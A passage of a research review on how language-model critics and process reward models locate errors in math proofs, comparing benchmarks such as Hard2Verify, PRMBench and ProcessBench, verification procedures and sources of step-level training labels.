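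Hard2Verify measures separately how often critics accept correct steps and how often they catch wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models', as expected if it is lenient toward its own work. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to find. GPT-5 did not have the same trouble with its own solutions. All three critics found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver.

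*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, controls for these differences. It models a judge's score as depending on the human score, the judge's general strictness, the particular proof and whether the judge and writer belong to the same model family. The same-family effect was negligible compared with the judges' leniency in particular areas of mathematics. This is the best-controlled of these studies, but it only compares model families, and a model may miss its own errors more often than those of other models in its family.

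In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes and checks proofs of open problems. In early versions, one model did both jobs in separate calls, so the checker could not see the writer's reasoning. It still accepted flawed proofs more often than the team wanted. The later system checks proofs in stages, covering the problem statement, citations and overall structure before the individual steps. With GPT-5.5 as both writer and checker, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts who had set the problems accepted all 17.

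A careful procedure can therefore make a model a useful critic of its own work, though 17 proofs is a small sample. A system that was wrong in 16% of its acceptances would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The count also doesn't show how many of the 197 proofs it rejected were valid.

### Research-level proofs

Olympiad proofs mostly use standard mathematics, while research proofs depend on specialist theorems and on conventions that experts rarely write down. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested critics on 21 proofs from First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set research questions for AI systems and graded the answers. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed.

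Sun compared a single prompt to GPT-5.4 with three methods that ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A critic got credit for a flawed proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs correctly rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
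| One prompt in Codex, with an instruction to be strict | 7.33 | 8 |
| Separate check of each sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-by-step procedure | 8 | 10 |

With the single prompt, the model missed more than two of the flawed proofs on average and rejected nearly three of the valid ones because it flagged nonexistent gaps or standard notation. When told to be strict, it rejected one additional valid proof on average and caught only a third of an additional flawed one.

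All three simpler methods accepted a flawed topology proof by Aletheia, an AI research agent. The proof is by contradiction, but the contradiction depends on a false rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. Aletheia states as a general fact that a particular version of this number doubles when one space covers another twice. The other steps use this rule correctly, so a critic unfamiliar with the subject has little reason to object.

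Sun's strict procedure makes the critic write out the reasoning that a step leaves implicit. The critic lists what the step takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from the literature and which routine facts it uses. Each step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" only when every outside claim has a proof or a precise source. The critic can mark a step "flawed" only if it can state a specific false claim or invalid inference, and it then re-examines the flaw to check that it isn't a quibble. It rejects the whole proof if a flaw survives this check, or if five further attempts bring no progress on the open steps.

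The procedure caught every flawed proof and rejected the same three valid proofs in all three runs. The last rule partly explains these rejections, because a proof fails when the critic can't confirm it, even if the critic has found nothing false.

Two of the three rejected proofs answer a question about a kernel matrix K, which records how similar each pair of data points is. Its diagonal holds each point's similarity to itself. In the problem, K is positive semi-definite, meaning that vᵀKv is at least 0 for every vector v. Both proofs invert entries of K one by one. The critic objected that a positive semi-definite matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and zero has no inverse. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) is positive semi-definite.

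The objection was technically correct. The experts had accepted the proofs because they took for granted that the kernels have strictly positive diagonals, as the kernels normally used in this field do. Adding the assumption would repair the proofs. The critic's comment would help an author who wanted to state the result precisely, but its verdict was wrong by the experts' standard. Under the ProcessBench rule, which counts a missing condition as an error, an annotator could have sided with the critic. Some of the over-flagging that studies measure on research proofs is therefore disagreement about how much a proof may leave unstated.

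The third rejection also came from a convention. Specialists assume that the groups in the problem are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition does not require this. When Sun gave the critic this assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, it verified the proof.

A correct verdict can also rest on a bad objection. Sun isolated the first argument of the flawed topology proof, stated the linearity assumption and ran the strict procedure ten times. The procedure rejected the proof nine times, but on the grounds that the false claim contradicted earlier statements. That isn't a fair objection to a proof by contradiction, which is meant to reach a contradiction.

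The strict procedure's advantage is small. Checking each sentence without Sun's detailed bookkeeping also got 18 of the 21 proofs right, accepting one more valid proof than the strict procedure but missing one more flawed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right from a single prompt to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussion of First Proof, and discarded runs of the other methods whose logs showed such exposure. If so, the perfect score doesn't measure how well the model would check a new proof.

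### Newer critics

Critics from 2026 find more of the errors in Hard2Verify than those from 2025. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. With the original Hard2Verify prompt, this found around 90% of the wrong steps. In 2025, GPT-5-Mini found 67.3% in a single run. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from pooling the eight runs, which also adds false alarms. Checking proofs rewritten into self-contained pieces caught about as many errors with fewer false alarms.

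These gains carried over less well to longer work. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. On these papers, the ordinary prompt found significantly fewer errors than the method that checks each piece separately. They report precision and recall for the marked errors, so their results don't show how often a 2026 model would correctly identify the first error.

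*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad proofs. Humans had judged each proof as a whole but had not marked where the errors were. Averaged over the prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but rejected valid proofs at nearly the same rate.

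Naik and colleagues found two common ways in which critics miss an error. A critic may repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it, or it may notice a gap, supply the missing argument itself and give the proof credit for it. Filling gaps helps a reader understand a proof, but it leads a grader to overlook the omissions that count as errors in Hard2Verify.

### When critics accept too much and when they object too much

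Critics are most likely to flag too few steps in a proof when the model is weak, when the missing justification is easy to supply, or when a false claim looks like a theorem from an unfamiliar field. They mostly flag too many when they are told to be strict or when a proof relies on unstated conventions. A strong model can therefore make either mistake, depending on how researchers use it.

One of the prompts Naik and colleagues tested asks for a strict step-by-step evaluation. It reduced the acceptance of flawed proofs to nearly zero for most models, but largely by making them reject valid proofs too. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy at high reasoning effort fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may miss the overall structure that resolves an apparent inconsistency.

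In Sun's study, checking proofs sentence by sentence improved results in both directions. The difference may arise because both of Sun's step-by-step methods require the critic to find a specific flaw and check it again before rejecting a proof. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and Sun's 21 proofs are too few to settle it.

Under-flagging remains a problem even for strong critics, especially when most of the proofs are wrong. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 attempts at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, although all 48 had critical errors. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution or taking a majority vote of five judgements did not fix the problem. For *LemmaBench* (2026), expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of research-level lemmas. They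 confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs that a language model had accepted, depending on which model wrote them.

How far anyone can trust a critic's acceptance depends on the share of valid proofs in the set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempted proofs are valid, and a critic accepts 90% of the valid ones and 15% of the flawed ones. It will accept 45 valid proofs and about 142 flawed ones, so only about a quarter of its acceptances will be right. On a set with equal numbers of valid and flawed proofs, about 86% would be right. For hard open problems, where most attempts fail, a critic that rejects a few valid proofs over unstated conventions will usually do less harm than one that accepts 15% of the flawed ones.

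## Controlled experiments on what makes an error hard to locate

Human-marked benchmarks measure how often critics fail, but the solutions in them differ in several ways at once. A harder problem usually has a longer solution, a subtler error and a less certain label. To find out which differences matter, researchers have varied the kind of error, the information the critic has, the method of checking and how solutions are divided into steps.

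### Planting errors of a chosen type

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K to include a particular type of error. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 labelled steps, including about 750 cases for each of eight error types. Another 165 cases are alternative correct solutions, which test whether critics flag errors in correct work.

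Critics judge every step. Their score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong steps. Only about 2 steps in 13 are wrong, so a critic that flags nothing still scores about 46. The table gives scores for the best PRM in the study, GPT-4o, and three volunteers with bachelor's degrees who judged a sample of 450 cases.

| What GPT-4o planted | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | People |
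|---|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary step | 50.4 | 57.0 | 80.2 |
| A loop back to an earlier step | 58.8 | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| A claim that contradicts known facts | 73.7 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| A step that contradicts another step | 71.1 | 69.7 | 85.0 |
| A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 72.2 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| A false claim stated with great confidence | 78.6 | 71.1 | 86.1 |
| A missing condition or assumption | 60.3 | 62.5 | 81.6 |
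| A true statement subtly altered | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| No error (alternative correct solutions) | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.2 |

Unnecessary steps were the hardest type for the PRM, which flagged only 5.4% of them, compared with 50.6% of the claims that contradict known facts. But an unnecessary step can be true, and a PRM learns to score correctness, so its low rate reflects a different definition of error more than a failure to detect errors. GPT-4o flagged 70.4% of the unnecessary steps, but also a third of the sound steps in the same solutions.

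Among the error types that make an argument invalid, missing conditions were the hardest for both the PRM and GPT-4o. People scored only about three points lower on them than on false claims, while GPT-4o scored almost ten points lower. A critic that only checks whether each line is true would not detect a missing condition, just as it would not detect the omitted case that Seed-OSS-36B missed in Hard2Verify.

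Some of the differences between error types may come from where the errors occur. On average, the first wrong step is step 6 for missing conditions, step 8 for false claims and step 11 for overconfident claims. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, detected later errors better, which may help explain why PRMs did best on overconfident claims. The accuracy of the commercial language models barely changed with position, so position probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's trouble with missing conditions.

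Many critics also missed errors of every type. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM, accepted 95.5% of the right steps but flagged only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of right steps and flagging 58.2% of wrong ones. The near-perfect scores on alternative correct solutions partly reflect this tendency to accept steps. MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on those solutions but flagged only 6.3% of wrong steps overall.

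### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Researchers who plant an error can control its type, but a model that inserts a mistake on request may not write the way a mistaken model does. One PRMBench case asks for the product of four terms of the form 1 + cos θ. The original solution correctly reduces it to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. GPT-4o's altered version then introduces the formula for a sum of sines, although the problem needs a product. After several steps it notes that this doesn't help, gives the right answer anyway and concludes that "the mistake didn't change the value", which a solver who was really mistaken would be unlikely to write.

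Steps 8 to 15 are labeled as wrong. Step 9 only states the correct formula for a sum of sines, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12. The first error would arguably be step 12 instead of step 8 under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, which excuses abandoned approaches. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost marks for accepting steps 9 and 11.

The planted errors also spread less. The first one comes on average at about step 8 of 13, but only two steps in the whole solution are wrong, so the solution usually returns to sound reasoning soon after. In Hard2Verify, where experts also marked steps that followed from an earlier mistake as errors, 42% of all steps were wrong. Natural errors in ProcessBench tend to come earlier than the planted ones.

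Song and colleagues had five volunteers check a tenth of the cases. The volunteers judged over 92% of the alterations to be plausible and of the intended type, but the rest may not be. PRMBench is therefore better evidence about which types of error are harder for critics to find than about how often critics would miss errors in real solutions.

### Giving the critic the right solution

A critic might fail to locate an error because it doesn't know how to solve the problem. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this by giving critics a correct reference solution. They used 1,002 wrong student attempts at grade-school problems, from a set they call VtG, and 2,077 wrong solutions to competition problems from PRM800K. Every solution was flawed and the critic had to name a step, so the experiment measures only how often critics pick the wrong step.

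Each critic saw the problem and the flawed solution in one of three settings:

- with no further help
- with the reference solution
- with a corrected version of the student's own solution

The critic itself wrote the corrected version beforehand, using the reference solution and changing only what was wrong in the student's work. Srivatsa and colleagues added this setting because a reference solution can be hard to compare with a student's. In their example about kitchens on a space station, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and uses no unknown. The corrected version keeps the student's method, so it should match the student's solution line by line until the first error.

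The table gives the share of solutions in which the critic named the right step.

| Critic | VtG: no help | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected | PRM800K: no help | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
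| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random step | 18.3 | | | 9.5 | | |

The reference solution helped every model except Qwen2.5-Math-72B on VtG. The corrected version usually helped more, especially on the longer PRM800K solutions. LearnLM, a model built for teaching, did little better with the corrected version than with the reference.

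Even when given a corrected copy of each solution, no critic named the right step in more than 65% of the grade-school solutions. Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 of the copies by hand and found at least 93% of them correct for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-72B. With a correct copy, the critic in principle only has to find the first line where the two solutions differ in substance. About half of the remaining wrong answers on VtG were within one step of the labeled error.

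The prompt may account for part of the failure. It told critics to write only the step number, so they could not compare the solutions in writing before answering. All six models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. On Hard2Verify, longer reasoning improved critics considerably, so the experiment cannot support the claim in the paper's title for newer critics.

Qwen2.5-Math-72B did worse on VtG with help than without it, and only about 70% of its corrected copies were right. In one example, the model left the student's first error in place and added contradictory values of x further down to reach the reference answer, though it could solve the same step correctly when working on the problem alone. Showing a critic the right answer can therefore lead it to make a flawed solution fit that answer instead of looking for the flaw.

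### Solving a problem and locating an error in it

Srivatsa and colleagues also tested whether a model locates errors better in the problems it can solve. They found at most a weak correlation, with a phi coefficient (which runs from −1 to 1) no higher than 0.134 for any model, dataset or setting. In some settings, a model that solved a problem was no more likely to find the student's error in it.

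This is compatible with Hard2Verify, where models that were better at solving hard problems were, roughly, also better critics. That ranking compares models with one another, while the phi coefficient compares one model's results across problems. On the PRM800K problems, the models in Srivatsa and colleagues' study mostly follow the Hard2Verify pattern. Llama-3-70B solved 48% of the problems and located 20% of the errors without help, GPT-4o solved 76% and located 39%, and LearnLM solved 85% and located 43%. The exception is again Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which solved 87% and located 22%. A stronger general model tends to be a better critic, but whether it solves a particular problem is a weak predictor of whether it will find the error there.

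The study then trained a classifier to predict which errors a critic would locate. The most useful feature was how closely the reference matched the student's work before the error (17.9% of total importance), followed by the relative position of the error (13.1%). Whether the critic could solve the problem contributed 1.1%. These percentages are only suggestive, since this importance measure tends to favour features with many values over yes-or-no ones.

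Critics also misplaced different kinds of error in different directions. When a student had misunderstood the question, they tended to name a step much later than the real error. A misreading may become visible only near the end of a solution. When a quantity was missing or extra, they tended to name a step slightly too early. Their mistakes in locating calculation errors showed no clear direction.

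### Where an error begins and where it becomes visible

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, built a method around this delay. Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and a length of 7, and a solution tries to find its area:

- Paragraph 0: the length and width add up to 20.
- Paragraph 1: the width is 20 − 7 = 13.
- Paragraph 2: the area is 7 × 13 = 91.
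- Paragraph 3: as a check, the perimeter is 2 × (7 + 13) = 20.

The first error is in paragraph 0, because the length and width should add up to half the perimeter. A critic that mostly checks arithmetic would accept the first three paragraphs and object to paragraph 3, where 20 should be 40. That objection is correct, but it locates the error where it becomes visible, three paragraphs after it begins.

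The method, called Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), needs no training and runs on an ordinary language model:

1. The model checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. PRO flags a step that fails.
2. If the step passes, the model checks whether it gives a sound basis for the next one. If it does not, the model splits the two steps into smaller pieces and checks again, and PRO flags the step if the problem remains.
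3. The first flag serves as an anchor. The model reads the whole solution and lists the steps where the error could have begun. PRO keeps up to five candidates, including the anchor.
4. The model rewrites each candidate step and tests whether the repaired version fits its surroundings.
5. The model chooses the origin from the candidates, using their order, the position of the anchor and the results of the repairs.

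Wang and colleagues prove that adding the stage 2 check can never make the first flag come later than with the stage 1 check alone. This is true of any added check, because it can only add flags. Some of the added flags will be false, so such a method will probably reject more correct solutions unless the later stages make up for it.

The repair test can also reject the correct repair when later paragraphs rely on the error. Correcting paragraph 0 of the rectangle solution gives a length and width that add up to 10. That no longer supports the width of 13 in paragraph 1, so the correction would fail the test even though the error began in paragraph 0. The last stage also weighs other evidence and can still choose paragraph 0, but the repair results would count against that choice.

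Wang and colleagues compared PRO with Graph of Verification, a method that checks each part of a solution only against what comes before it. They used the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench and 450 written answers to medical questions, half of them with a planted error. The table gives error accuracy, then correct accuracy.

| Model | ProcessBench: forward checks | ProcessBench: PRO | Medical: forward checks | Medical: PRO |
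|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 / 94.8 | 68.1 / 94.3 | 27.6 / 81.8 | 40.0 / 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 / 97.4 | 76.8 / 90.7 | 28.9 / 80.4 | 38.2 / 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 / 95.3 | 80.7 / 95.3 | 33.8 / 59.1 | 42.2 / 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 / 93.3 | 70.5 / 92.7 | 12.4 / 88.4 | 27.1 / 86.7 |

On ProcessBench, PRO made a clear difference only for Qwen2.5-72B, where it located 12 more errors but rejected 13 more correct solutions. GSM8K solutions are short, so an error has few later steps to affect.

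PRO located more errors in the medical answers with all four models, but three of the models also rejected many more sound answers. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 28 more errors and rejected 24 more sound answers. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which located 33 more errors and rejected only 4 more sound answers. Balanced F1 rose with every model, partly because it is more sensitive to the lower of the two rates.

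The best evidence for the idea comes from a structured arithmetic task whose chain of steps can vary in length. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored about one point below the forward checks on the shortest problems (98.4 against 99.4) and about ten points above them on the longest (56.5 against 46.6). This pattern would be expected if longer chains put more distance between an error and its first visible effect. But longer problems also differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't vary that distance separately.

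Wang and colleagues then tested PRO with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench. The full method had a balanced F1 of 79.1. It fell to 69.3 without the check on the next step, to 64.5 without the closer look at smaller pieces, and to 57.8 without the stages that search for the origin. Removing all three gave 68.6, better than removing only the search. The extra checks therefore seem to lower the score unless a later stage corrects the position of the flag.

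One of these results is hard to reconcile with the described procedure. The search for an origin can move a flag but not remove it, so dropping the search should leave correct accuracy at 94.3. The published scores imply that it fell to about 81. Until this mismatch is explained, the ablation is weak evidence of how much each part contributes.

### Numbered thoughts and running text

A critic can also misplace an error because the solution has no clear steps to point to. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, asked eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters to find errors in their own reasoning. In one condition, a model wrote its solution as a series of thoughts, each limited to a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the final answer didn't match the answer key, the model had to give the number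 of the first wrong thought. In the other condition, it wrote ordinary text and had to quote the faulty passage.

The researchers then discarded everything from the named error onward and had the model continue from the remaining text. They called this text clean if it stopped before the first real error. It was clean in about 60% to 80% of the attempts with numbered thoughts, compared with 30% to 45% of those with running text. In running text, models tended to quote a passage after the real error. Continuing from clean text produced a right answer two to four times as often as continuing from text that still contained the error.

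A model could ensure that no mistake came before the thought it named by always naming its first thought as the error. The larger models' answers clustered around the reference position, so they did not do this. Smaller models more often named a thought that came too late.

The comparison with running text has two weaknesses. First, the models wrote different solutions in the two conditions and gave their answers in different forms, so the benefit may not come only from clearer boundaries. Second, the errors were marked by three other language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and not by people. These three agreed on the exact thought in 51% of cases, and when they disagreed, the earliest answer counted. They agreed less on running text, and if the same rule applied there, the earliest of their three answers would often fall too early. The tested models' answers would then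 look later, relative to the error, than they were.

Most first-error benchmarks number the steps in advance. If numbering makes errors easier to locate, the benchmark scores overstate how well the same critics would locate an error in continuous prose.

Samanta and colleagues also removed the answer key, so each model had to judge whether its own solution was wrong. With a single check per round, the procedure made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. The models became worse at recognising correct answers as the rounds went on.

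Sometimes a model judged its solution wrong but could not find a faulty thought. In runs that ended this way, the procedure had broken 51.3% of the initially right answers and fixed only 2.0% of the wrong ones. Restoring the original answer in these runs, and in runs that reached the limit on rounds, turned the overall loss into a gain for most models. Asking a critic to locate the error can therefore expose some of its false objections.

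### Causes of missing and of misplacing an error

The clearest cause of missed errors in these experiments is that the solution leaves something out. Missing conditions remained hard for GPT-4o to detect, even though the position of an error made little difference to it. Some other apparent misses, such as PRMs accepting unnecessary steps, come from disagreement about what counts as an error. A general readiness to accept steps also contributes to misses for every type of error.

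The evidence on misplacement is better controlled, because Srivatsa and colleagues kept the solutions and models the same and changed only the information the models received. On the PRM800K solutions, giving the models a corrected copy in the student's own style raised accuracy by 9 to 24 points for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Lack of a comparable correct solution is therefore a cause of misplacement, though not the only one. The delay between an error and its visible effect is a plausible second cause, supported by the late answers on misread questions and by PRO's results on long chains. The evidence that unclear step boundaries cause misplacement is weaker, because it relies on labels from other models.

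## Where the training labels come from

Training a critic takes far more labelled solutions than testing one. ProcessBench had at least three experts label each of its 3,400 solutions, and training sets can contain hundreds of thousands. Developers have therefore sought cheaper labels by inferring them from final answers, asking another language model or using proof-checking software. The definition of a good step and the kinds of labelling errors vary between these methods, and both affect whether the trained critic flags too many or too few steps.

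### Human labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a model's solutions to grade-school problems. A step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right answer from there without undoing it. Every later step also counted as incorrect, so a single mark labelled every step in the solution. The final dataset had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

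PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable, easy to verify and useful for reaching the answer. A neutral step met the first three conditions but made no progress, and every other step was negative. A labeller could therefore reject a correct step because its calculation was too hard to check.

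In a first phase, which produced 5% of the labels, labellers chose among several possible next steps and could write their own if all were bad, so the solution continued past an error. These solutions often got stuck in reasonable steps that led nowhere. For the other 95%, the team generated whole solutions in advance and ended the task at the first step labelled negative, which took little more work than judging the whole solution.

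Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to be useful for training. They retrained the PRM between ten rounds of labelling. In a smaller simulation, with labels from a large PRM instead of people, this method needed about 2.6 times less data than choosing solutions at random.

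As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. Despite the many flawed solutions, a critic trained on these labels tends to be lenient. For example, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K passed most of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located fewer than a third of the errors.

### Labels inferred from the final answer

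*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with an automatic procedure. It defines a good step as one that could lead to the right answer. To label a step, a language model reads the solution up to that point and finishes it several times, and software compares each final answer with the answer key. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise.

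Suppose a model writes eight continuations from a step and three reach the right answer. The soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations and trained their PRM on hard labels, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

The labels were good enough to improve other models. Training with rewards from the PRM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. But this gain is weak evidence that the PRM can find the first error, because the labels can be wrong in two ways.

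- **A wrong step can get a good label.** If the step contains a slip and three of the eight continuations notice and repair it, the hard label is still 1. The first 0 may come several steps later, or never, so the training data puts the error too late or leaves it out.
- **A right step can get a bad label.** If the step is a sound start to an olympiad problem that the model can't finish, all eight continuations fail, and both kinds of label are 0.

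More continuations would not solve this. Each continuation could have a 10% chance of ending correctly both after a sound step on a hard problem and after a blunder on an easier one. All eight would then fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸) for either step. With 100 continuations, both steps would nearly always get a hard label of 1 and a soft label of about 0.1.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects in a PRM trained on such labels. The PRM gave 40.3 out of 100 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, and 88.9 to a step in another solution that treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37.

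### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues began with continuation labels too. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each and ran eight continuations from every step. They deleted all steps after the first one labelled wrong. The PRMs trained on hard and soft labels had the same average balanced F1 on ProcessBench, 40.2. The one trained on hard labels rejected 72% of the correct solutions in OlympiadBench and 58% of those in Omni-MATH.

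They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from four sources. The first was Math-Shepherd, and the second was continuation labels on 860,000 solutions of their own. For the third, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the same solutions paragraph by paragraph, stopping at the first error. The fourth was PRM800K. The table gives error accuracy, then correct accuracy. Its last row is a later model, which the next part of this section explains.

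| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 46.5 |
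| People, PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Continuations and judge agree | 72.0 / 96.4 | 68.0 / 90.4 | 55.7 / 85.5 | 55.2 / 83.0 | 73.5 |

The two rows for the Qwen data are the most direct comparison, because only the labels differ. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on continuation labels wrongly flagged about 110 of the 241 correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels flagged 11. The PRM trained on continuation labels also located fewer of the 759 errors, 92 against 169. Its labels made it flag too often on hard problems, where sound steps are most likely to get a 0. On GSM8K, where continuations usually succeed, it passed 91.2% of the correct solutions and located more errors than the PRM trained on human labels.

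The judge's labels had the opposite effect. The PRM trained on them passed at least 94% of the correct solutions in every set, but it located fewer errors than the judge does when used directly as a critic. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is already lenient on Omni-MATH, and the PRM seems to have learned that leniency but not all of the judge's ability to locate errors.

Continuation labels do not always lead to over-flagging. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted almost everything and located only 4% of the errors on Omni-MATH. The two datasets use different problems, solutions and continuing models, any of which could change how often a sound step gets a 0. Zhang and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters.

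As expected, the model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels rarely located errors that a model can recover from. On the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, it located 3.8% of first errors on average, compared with 38.2% for the same model trained on PRM800K.

Zhang and colleagues found another sign that some PRMs judge answers more than steps. When tested on eight sampled solutions per problem, four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the final step the lowest score in over 40% of solutions. The researchers attribute this to developers tuning PRMs only to pick solutions with right answers. Such a PRM will often flag an error late, at the line where the wrong answer appears.

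### Keeping only the labels that agree

To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods and kept a solution only if both located the first error at the same step. For example, they discarded a solution if the judge marked step 3 as the first error but the continuations first failed at step 5.

The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In a larger experiment, the filter cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million and improved results for both hard and soft labels.

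Hard labels then did much better than soft ones, a difference that the noise had probably hidden. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn. They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation to count a step as good, and the results got worse each time they raised the number. A higher threshold presumably labels more of the sound steps on hard problems as bad.

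The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data with hard labels, averaged 73.5. On Omni-MATH it located about 419 errors, compared with 226 for the PRM trained on human labels. It also wrongly flagged slightly more correct solutions, 41 instead of 33.

Much of the rise to 73.5 probably came from the larger dataset rather than the filter, because on the 860,000 solutions the filtered labels performed only as well as the judge's labels, which gave an average of 46.5. Requiring the two methods to agree also doesn't remove mistakes that both make. If the judge overlooks a wrong step and a continuation recovers from it, the step stays in the data as correct.

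### Correcting noisy labels

Xie and colleagues tried to repair continuation labels instead of discarding them, starting with wrong steps that had good labels. For each continuation that reached the right answer, a small language model checked whether a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counted as a failure for that step. In the earlier example, the step's hard label would change from 1 to 0 if all three successful continuations had explicitly corrected it, and would otherwise stay at 1.

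This brings the automatic definition closer to the rule Uesato and colleagues used for human labeling, which counted a step as a mistake if the solver had to undo it.

The next stage was meant to fix the labels of correct steps that had been mislabelled. Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on the corrected data and had it score every step again. Where its score differed from the label by more than a set threshold, the score became the new label. For example, a step labelled 0 that the PRM scored at 0.9 would get a new label of 0.9. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels. They repeated this process three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

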